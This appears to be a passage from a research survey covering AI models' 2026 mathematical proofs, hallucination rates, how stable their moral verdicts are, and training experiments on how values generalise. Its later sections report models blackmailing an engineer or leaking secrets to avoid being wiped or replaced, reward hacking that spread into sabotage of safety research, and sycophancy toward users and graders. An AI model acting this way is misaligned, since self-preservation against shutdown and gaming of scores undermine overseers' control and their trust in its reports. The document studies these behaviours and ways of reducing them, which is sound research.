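Misleading content still affects all eight models that Lyu and colleagues tested, and a model that does better on ordinary problems won't necessarily resist it. Most of these failures look more like norm lapses than transfer failures, because the agents could usually solve the same problem when it contained no errors. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask each agent separately whether the premise or figure was correct. An agent that can't tell needs better knowledge of the subject.

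## How frontier models perform on unsolved problems and unanswerable questions

The scrambled competition problems had known answers, and a model might have seen the originals in training. It can't have seen the solution to an unsolved problem, because nobody has written one down.

In 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The doubling numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set can never fall below some fixed fraction of the largest member of a doubling set of the same size. The model proved that, with enough numbers, the fraction can be as small as one likes. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski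 and Bloom, describes the proof, which the model wrote in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

### Proofs that no text contained

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns tasks such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best split of a large network is extremely hard, so programmers use quicker methods that guarantee a result within a certain percentage of the best. The conjecture implies that, for many such tasks, guaranteeing even a slightly better result than the standard method does is as hard as solving a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

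Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets someone detect errors by reading only a few symbols. The new proof uses neither the long code nor the short code, two existing constructions.

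In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for how prime numbers are spaced. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson titled his post about it *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, an ironic use of a 2021 term for language models that supposedly only stitch together what they have read. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that a quantity called the permanent of a table of numbers has no short recipe made of additions and multiplications. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the two proofs set different minimum lengths for the recipe, so they are not the same argument.

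To estimate what share of mathematics such successes represent, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four. The ranking measures fame more than difficulty, but it doesn't depend on which problems AI happened to solve. djbinder also found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

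These results show that language models can do more than repeat familiar cases when they reason. The models had no solutions to copy, and one result contradicted expert opinion. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently with the help of a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. Most people in the field expected that it couldn't, but OpenAI's model proved that it could. A system that only transmitted prevailing opinion would have been more likely to look for a proof of the expected answer. Astra also did not just reproduce one stored argument for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom had it attempt some of the Erdős problems several times, and on a first inspection its four proofs of one conjecture contained three distinct arguments.

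Many of the proofs arguably recombine known techniques, but applying a technique to very different problems is far transfer, which mathematicians do all the time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The failure of Zhao's small models on new combinations of operations therefore does not reflect a general limit on systems trained on text.

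### What a checker rewards

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for testing a model's reasoning because the proof checker Lean can accept or reject a formal proof without human help, whereas no comparable program exists for an essay on foreign policy. With Lean, a model can discard failed proofs as it works, and developers can reward valid ones in training.

Even in mathematics, Lean enforces only some of the norms. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant and confusing. Lean accepts any valid step, however obscure, whereas the human sceptic in Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction must be able to follow each step. When Moshkovitz asked Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, it put together a reasonable answer from claims scattered through the paper. So a model could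 explain at least some of the argument on request, although nobody had made a clear explanation a condition of success. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and exposition in future releases.

Published proofs also show a model at its best. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a success rate of about 9%. The rate is lower if only full solutions count, since they made up 63% of the results. It also depends heavily on the choice of problems, and an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a figure of 45%. Human guidance is a smaller concern, since OpenAI said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, though the company published the prompts for only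 ten results.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to avoid these problems. Before any model tried them, Bloom chose 68 Erdős-style conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and seemed especially interesting and difficult. Five models then had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The pre-release GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. After many more attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, including the problem from 1931. The additional attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test.

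Astra's performance was very uneven. It resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. Most of the problems seem to have been either within the model's reach or well outside it. OpenAI's October results came from a newer model, so the 3% score in the main test is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The unevenness matters more than the score, because someone with a new problem can't easily tell whether it is within a model's reach.

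A model would be more useful if it reported when it was stuck. The benchmark can't test whether models do this, because each run continues until the model submits a valid proof or its budget runs out.

### Answering without knowing

The AA-Omniscience test measures how well models follow the norm of admitting ignorance, which proof checkers don't enforce. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the test, asking each model 3,000 factual questions on a wide range of subjects. All the questions have answers, but models can't look them up, so a question is unanswerable for a model that never learned the fact. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models get one try at each question and write their own answers. The questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

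The firm reports accuracy separately from what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Each model ran at a high or maximum effort setting.

| Model | Month reported (2026) | Hallucination rate (%) |
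|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4 |

The top figure, Astra's 59%, is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. A model that gets 2,000 of the 3,000 questions right and gives wrong answers to 590 of the other 1,000 would also have a rate of 59%, but only 23% of its answers would be wrong. A second model that gets 1,000 right and gives wrong answers to 700 of the other 2,000 would have a rate of only 35%, but 41% of its answers would be wrong. Someone who just wants correct facts would be better off with the first model, even though it is less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly.

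The firm's denominator is the better choice for measuring the norm. If the firm divided wrong answers by all questions, a model could improve its score just by learning more facts, while still guessing whenever it didn't know the answer.

The rate can understate guessing, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer and drops out of the calculation. If a model doesn't know 50 answers, guesses at 30 and gets 6 of those right, it has 24 wrong answers among 44 misses. That gives a rate of 55%, although it guessed 60% of the time. The rate can also overstate guessing, because a model may sincerely take a false answer to be true, like a person who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Such an answer is wrong, but it doesn't break the norm of admitting the gaps one knows about. AA-Omniscience can't distinguish these sincere mistakes from wrong guesses.

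Even so, knowledge alone doesn't determine the rate. In the original version of the test, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 a rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, then, each missed 61, but Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49. (These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the firm has since replaced or revised some of the questions.)

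Scoring that penalises wrong answers can make guessing less attractive. In the firm's overall index of model ability, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model that answers half the questions correctly and almost never guesses at the rest, one more right answer would raise the index about as much as one more wrong answer would lower it, so guessing improves the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. A developer who used a similar rule in training would partly enforce the norm, at least on questions with known answers.

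### Judging which research is worth doing

Researchers also have to decide what to work on, and few of those decisions can be checked against a known answer. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement of research with 92 pairs of proposals for work on AI safety. The best model's choices matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so the best model's result was at the edge of what chance would produce.

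Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, small differences between models mean little, but the results show no sign of the rapid improvement that mathematicians saw over the same months. The labels may also reflect the tastes of one research community, and a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right. Nobody will know until someone carries out the proposed research, which makes it much harder to train models in this kind of judgement than in proof.

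### Ability without adherence

The models may simply lack a skill that TASTE requires, but greater ability doesn't seem to prevent the guessing on AA-Omniscience. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest hallucination rate in the table, although its accuracy on the test was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. Google's Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, nine points more than Argon's score in Artificial Analysis (2026), yet its hallucination rate was almost three times as high. Lyu's scientific agents showed a similar gap when they completed nearly every stage of a task with corrupted data.

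Mowshowitz (2026) describes much the same split in everyday use. According to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what a user wants, and seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression, but it fits a model whose training rewarded results more consistently than restraint.

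A model can evidently be among the most capable of its time and still seldom answer when it doesn't know. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, on an earlier version of the overall index. Argon's scores rose partly because it hallucinated less, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google and OpenAI both pretrain their models on human writing, so the gap between 4% and 59% probably comes more from what each company rewarded afterwards than from the norms in that writing.

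## Tests of moral judgement in models under changed wording and perspective

Moral questions have no answer key, but researchers can still run perturbation tests on them, for example by changing the weather on the day of a family quarrel to see whether a model's judgement changes. These tests cover only what Heyes calls "comment", not how models behave when they act as agents.

### Rewriting other people's quarrels

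On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask readers who was in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from this forum for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. The posts date from January to March 2025, recent enough that the models were less likely to have trained on them.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. Three rewrites made surface changes, such as adding that the day was unusually warm. Two retold the story in a different voice. Six added a sentence meant to sway the reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the conflict, though one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

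GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged every version. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each of the 129,156 verdicts with the most common of the same model's three verdicts on the original post. They also changed the format of the task for a smaller sample. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, except in the first row, which gives the percentage of original posts on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same.

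| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three readings) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface detail | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive sentence | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Retelling in another voice | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
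| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface changes as noise, since 7.5% is no higher than the 8.3% in the first row. This comparison slightly favours the models, because a post counts towards the 8.3% if any of three readings differed, whereas each altered version had only one reading. The rate for a single repeat must be below 8.3%, so surface changes probably did flip a few verdicts.

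Sentences meant to persuade the models sometimes had the opposite effect. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her very anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version. When his closing question about whether he was in the wrong was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

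Retelling had a much larger effect. Of the 2,939 dilemmas, 37.9% were stable under the surface changes but flipped when the story was retold in a new voice. Just over half of the flips after retelling moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or from cleared to blamed, and the second was more common. The 37.9% is a share of dilemmas, each of which received eight verdicts after retelling, from four models on two versions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't state how many of the eight had to change for a dilemma to count as flipped.

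### One dilemma told twice

In one original post, the narrator had dated "my ex" for around seven months. He gave the narrator his old gaming chair "cuz I needed one", and said to keep it after they broke up. In the third-person version, "the main person" dated "their partner" for around seven months, and the partner gave them an old gaming chair and told them to keep it. At least three of the four models gave different verdicts on the two versions.

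Both versions mention the chair and the permission to keep it. But the third-person version changes "my ex" to "their partner", which could suggest that the couple are still together, and it loses the chatty tone. The models also chose from different labels. They judged the original post with the forum's own, such as "You're the Asshole", and the third-person version with labels such as "Main at fault". A different verdict could therefore come from the change in voice, the lost details or the new labels.

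The other retelling kept the narrator as "I" and removed only the forum's vocabulary, so that a question beginning with the forum's abbreviation became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It also used new labels. This version flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Most of what the study calls a point-of-view effect therefore appeared even when the point of view stayed the same, which suggests that the voice was not the main cause. The researchers would have had to use one set of labels throughout to isolate the effect of viewpoint.

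### The same question in a different format

For the last three rows of the table, the models judged 100 original posts. In one format, they had to give an explanation before the verdict. Another format moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. GPT-4.1's verdicts were the most stable when the story changed, but moving the instructions was enough to change 39% of them.

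When the models received a dilemma without any instructions, they mostly offered support and practical advice. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The 55% flip rate for this format is less reliable than the others because another model had to sort the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and its labels matched those of human raters only about half the time. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator.

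Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's samples aren't quite comparable enough to support their conclusion that format matters more than any change to the story. They chose the texts for the format tests so that the four main verdicts appeared equally often, so GPT-4.1 had blamed either everyone or no one in half of them, and those verdicts change most easily. In the full collection, over half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these are the most stable. The format effects would probably be smaller on an ordinary selection of posts, though still hard to dismiss.

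Longer reasoning barely made the models' verdicts more consistent across formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 69% of the time when it reasoned at length and 68% when it did not. DeepSeek's reasoning model was more consistent than its ordinary counterpart by less than three percentage points.

### Newer models

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some of their successors are steadier in at least one respect. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured bias toward one answer in yes-or-no moral verdicts, with zero meaning no bias. GPT-5.5 scored about 0.10 when it answered directly and very close to zero when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.32 even with some reasoning, so the improvement doesn't extend to every recent model.

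Newer models still tend to side with the person they are talking to. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged an action independently and in reply to the user who had done it. Claude was the least likely to switch from blaming the user to clearing them, but it still did so in 27.7% of cases and never switched the other way. Neither study repeated the retelling test, so the 24.3% flip rate describes an earlier generation of models.

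### Why a stable verdict can be wrong

*Consistency* means that a verdict stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, and *validity* means that the facts of the case support it. If the changes really are irrelevant, a model that gives inconsistent verdicts must be wrong at least some of the time. But a consistent model can also be wrong, even in every case. For example, a model that tells every narrator they did nothing wrong will give the same verdict however the case is worded, but if half the narrators behaved badly, half its verdicts are mistaken.

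A model's answer should sometimes change when the other person in a dispute asks the question. If Ann and Ben quarrel over a loan and each asks a model who was at fault, it may answer "not you" to both. These identical answers contradict each other unless neither was at fault.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that training can improve one of these qualities without the other. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both competing duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical standpoints. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, reading each pair in both orders, and reinforcement learning favoured the winning arguments. If the preference changed with the order, the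 pair counted as a tie.

They also tried putting four worked examples in the model's prompt instead of training it. Targeted examples demonstrated the behaviour under test, with one set for the order of options and another for siding with narrators, while random examples did not. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Four targeted examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
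| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Sides with the narrator in both tellings of a dispute | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable (one of five) | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

Training more than halved the model's reversals on ambiguous dilemmas but barely changed how often it sided with the narrator. This is unsurprising because the reward went to the better of two arguments about the same story, which didn't encourage the model to doubt the story itself. The trained model also used "must" and "should" more and hedged less, which makes its advice sound more authoritative without making it more accurate.

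Training made the model's verdicts more consistent, but the improvement does not seem to have transferred to judging arguments. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the trained model compare arguments written by people, the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

Four examples did more than the training, but they also made other results worse. Almost any examples reduced the effect of swapping the options, but only the targeted ones reduced siding with the narrator. These also made the model accept the user's framing far more often. With the examples targeted at the order of options, the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without examples. Still, the drop in siding with the narrator from 45.3% to 26.8% suggests that the model could already judge disputes more evenly and usually didn't,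 which is closer to a norm lapse than to a missing ability. But the examples may just have made it harsher on everyone.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, though two variants of the training, with one run each, produced the same split between consistency and validity. The framing figures also depend heavily on which model scores the replies. Before training, 5% of the model's replies accepted the user's framing by its own scoring, compared with 54% by a larger model's scoring. Both figures rose after training.

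Models may learn to please the narrator from the examples developers use in fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed SmolLM3, another small model, through its training. The share of replies that offered validation to posters the forum had blamed rose from 5% to 62% after fine-tuning on examples, then fell to 53% in the final model, after further training on preferences between answers.

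### Verdicts in different languages

When a model judges a dilemma differently in Chinese and English, the cause could be the language it reads or the language it reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by having nine models reason in Chinese about English dilemmas and in English about Chinese ones. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

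On 847 posts from the same Reddit forum, switching the language of reasoning changed the share of narrators a model blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, and switching the language of the post changed it by 3.5. A set of 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection gave nearly the same figures. Models were usually more lenient when everything was in Chinese. They gave much the same relative weight to considerations such as harm and loyalty in both languages, so they seem to have become more lenient without changing their priorities. However, some of the leniency may come from shorter reasoning, since their Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts.

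The human baseline in this study is limited. The 13 models for which Li and colleagues had English results were more lenient than the people who comment on the forum, blaming 39.6% of the narrators on average compared with 53.6%. For the Chinese dilemmas, the researchers converted answers to multiple-choice questions into verdicts, which gave a baseline of 50% but is a weaker guide to how people judge. Neither baseline shows how much people's verdicts would change between languages.

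In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a better baseline for judging each language separately. They compared the choices of 13 open models with the majority choices of people who had judged dilemmas in their own language, using 194 dilemmas for each of six languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models evidently don't adopt a community's norms just because they are using its language.

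Many of the models may have been unable to do the task in Hindi, so the lowest scores may have little to do with morality. A model that always chose the same answer would score about 0.33 if the two possible answers were equally common. Costa and colleagues used a train-switching dilemma that made this kind of explanation unlikely for people, but Farid and colleagues have no such control.

### Are some of these changes reasonable?

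A first-person account gives one side of a quarrel, and the narrator may have left things out. A neutral third-person account reads more like established fact, so a careful reader could reasonably trust the two to different degrees. The man in the tea dilemma also revealed something about his attitude when he stopped asking whether he was wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that retelling a dilemma can subtly change how intentional an act seems or how close the people are.

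*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) extends this argument to what users tell a model about their own views. The eight models it tested moved towards views close to their own but not towards views too far away, and gave the same content different weight depending on its source. It concludes that siding with users is the visible part of a broader mechanism for updating beliefs. That seems plausible, and a model that ignored everything a user said about a dispute would be a poor adviser. But the position of the instructions and the order of the options contain no information about who mistreated whom, so this argument can't justify the changes they cause.

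People's verdicts also shift, as the foreign-language effect shows, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have absorbed similar associations from text in different languages. To find out whether models' verdicts shift more than people's, researchers would need to give models and people the same altered dilemmas with the same answer options. Each person should read only one version, chosen at random, because someone who had read both would remember their first answer.

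This design measures the change in the share of people who blame the narrator, which can be very different from the number of individuals who change their minds. When Li and colleagues kept the language of the dilemma fixed and changed the language of reasoning, about 19% of verdicts flipped, but the share of narrators blamed moved by only about 7 points because many of the flips cancelled out. Comparing that 19% with the 13-point rise in Costa and colleagues' first experiment would therefore be misleading. To count flips in people, researchers would have to question the same people twice, weeks apart, and give some of them the unchanged version both times to see how often their answers change anyway.

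According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, larger models largely share people's overall preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but their answers are almost uniform where people are divided. This uniformity could make a model seem more sensitive to wording than people are. If a change of wording reduced the share of people who blame the narrator from 55% to 45%, a model that always gives the majority answer would go from always blaming the narrator to never doing so, even though it had matched the majority both times.

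None of these studies of viewpoint or language fully compares models with people, so it is still unknown whether people would also change their minds about the gaming chair. People checked some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites, but nobody judged the dilemmas in them. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average score for a set of dilemmas was 3.30 in the narrator's role and 1.82 in the role of the narrator's opponent, but the paper acknowledges that it has no human data for comparison. Research on other biases has come closer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, cited in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that models show amplified versions of human biases in moral decisions.

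## Training experiments on how far taught values generalise

Rewording a moral dilemma can show how steady a model's verdicts are, but not why. To look for causes, researchers train copies of one model on different material, then test each copy in a situation unlike anything in that material. Most of these experiments measure both what a model does as an agent and how it judges other people.

Several of them use a scenario from 2025. A model handles a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that a man called Kyle is about to have the model wiped and is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the model could threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle stops the wipe. Models from across the industry sometimes made such threats. One wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", then decided that its goal mattered more. This looks like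 a norm lapse, because the model evidently recognised that the norm applied.

### Showing the right action and explaining it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Before the training, the model gave in an average of 22% of the time across three staged temptations: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

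Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct this by training the model on examples of the right behaviour. They had Claude write similar scenarios, collected about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned it on them. This only cut the rate of misbehaviour to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the test.

They then collected new responses under an extra instruction to think carefully about an AI agent's role, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. In these responses, the model still resisted every temptation but discussed its ethical obligations more fully. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and using almost three times as much of this material cut it to about 1%. Results were similar when the compared sets had exactly 8,000 examples each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the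 difference.

The weaker set also contained some moral reasoning. In a published example from it, an assistant that inspects boat propellers refuses to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity". The comparison is therefore between a little moral reasoning and a lot of it.

The most surprising result was that training on about 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the advice conversations, the user had the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In one, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without a person's approval. The model declines to pick a number, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

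The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit of conduct. Training on test-like scenarios had improved the test results without a matching improvement in the audit. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

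As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The unrevised responses were also advice about dilemmas and presumably included reasons. If so, including reasons was not enough, and it mattered a great deal which reasons they were.

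### The same cheeses, two different lessons

Examples of good behaviour, like the sums in Kripke's puzzle, fit more than one rule. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which rule a model learns from such examples by explaining them beforehand. They did this during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, by training the model on invented documents, in many styles, that discuss how it should behave and why.

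In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In one set of documents, the model liked certain cheeses because they were affordable, and in the other because they were American. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats expressing these preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer affordable things when asked about art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

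The documents stated the values openly, so neither copy had to infer them from the chats about cheese. But copies trained on the documents but not the chats showed the values less strongly, so the same chats had evidently reinforced affordability in one copy and patriotism in the other.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agents. They trained two larger open models on documents about self-preservation, which explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They also fine-tuned the models on short conversations. In the test, the models worked as email agents and found out that they might be replaced. They could try to prevent this by leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models acted harmfully.

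| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no midtraining | 48 | 14 |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples the models needed by a factor of 10 to 60. But with up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without any midtraining. Explaining the rules first may therefore be a more efficient way to teach what a model could also learn from enough well-reasoned examples.

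### Knowing a rule and following it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted this method for Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. The researchers wrote documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, then fine-tuned the model on chats in which it showed those traits. They tested it in four settings unlike the training, such as playing a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse a delusion. The chats improved its behaviour in all four settings, and the documents improved it in most of them. However, the team spent many weeks getting no benefit from the documents, which often damaged the model's other abilities.

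Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked, but did not reliably show them in conversation. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, among their experimental models, the ones that remembered the constitution best also tended to do best on the blackmail test. Those models had all had some chat training after training on the documents. The two findings are consistent if documents mainly give a model knowledge of a norm and conversations teach it to act on that knowledge.

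In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to narrow the gap between what it says it will do and what it does. They asked the model how it handles a type of request, such as a request to encourage discrimination, and separately gave it a request of that type. Before training, a small Llama model said it would refuse such requests, but when given one, it agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward responses that matched the model's own stated rule. This cut its failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, without making it much more likely to refuse harmless ones.

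The model already had a suitable rule and learned to follow it without being taught a better rule or a new justification. This is consistent with the original problem being a norm lapse. However, the test only covered answers to requests, and an agent that discovers a chance to misbehave halfway through a task may be harder to train in this way.

### Bad and good conduct both spread

Values can also generalise when nobody wants them to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code also behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning a model to give false or unsafe medical advice (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). The model's medical answers got worse, as intended, but its score on general alignment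 questions also fell, by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In another 2025 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had read about *reward hacking* (getting a high score by cheating) and trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks whose scoring could be exploited. The models learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

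Jagadeesh and colleagues wanted to know whether good conduct would also spread. They generated conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. In one conversation, a manager wants new software on 620 working robots within 50 minutes so that their lights will look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances.

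These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and a comparison model had the same amount of ordinary training instead. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. Its improvements were statistically significant on 30 tests, and its declines were significant on three.

In a narrower version, all the special conversations were about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible programming tasks, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. This is a striking effect for health conversations to have on programming, but the model still cheated a lot.

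The researchers checked some simpler explanations. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of the 10 tests they reported, so the conversations alone were not responsible. The model trained on good traits refused more often than the comparison model, in 24% of responses on the safety tests compared with 13%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only questions that neither model refused.

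The model also seemed harder to corrupt. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

### Are reasons what makes a norm robust?

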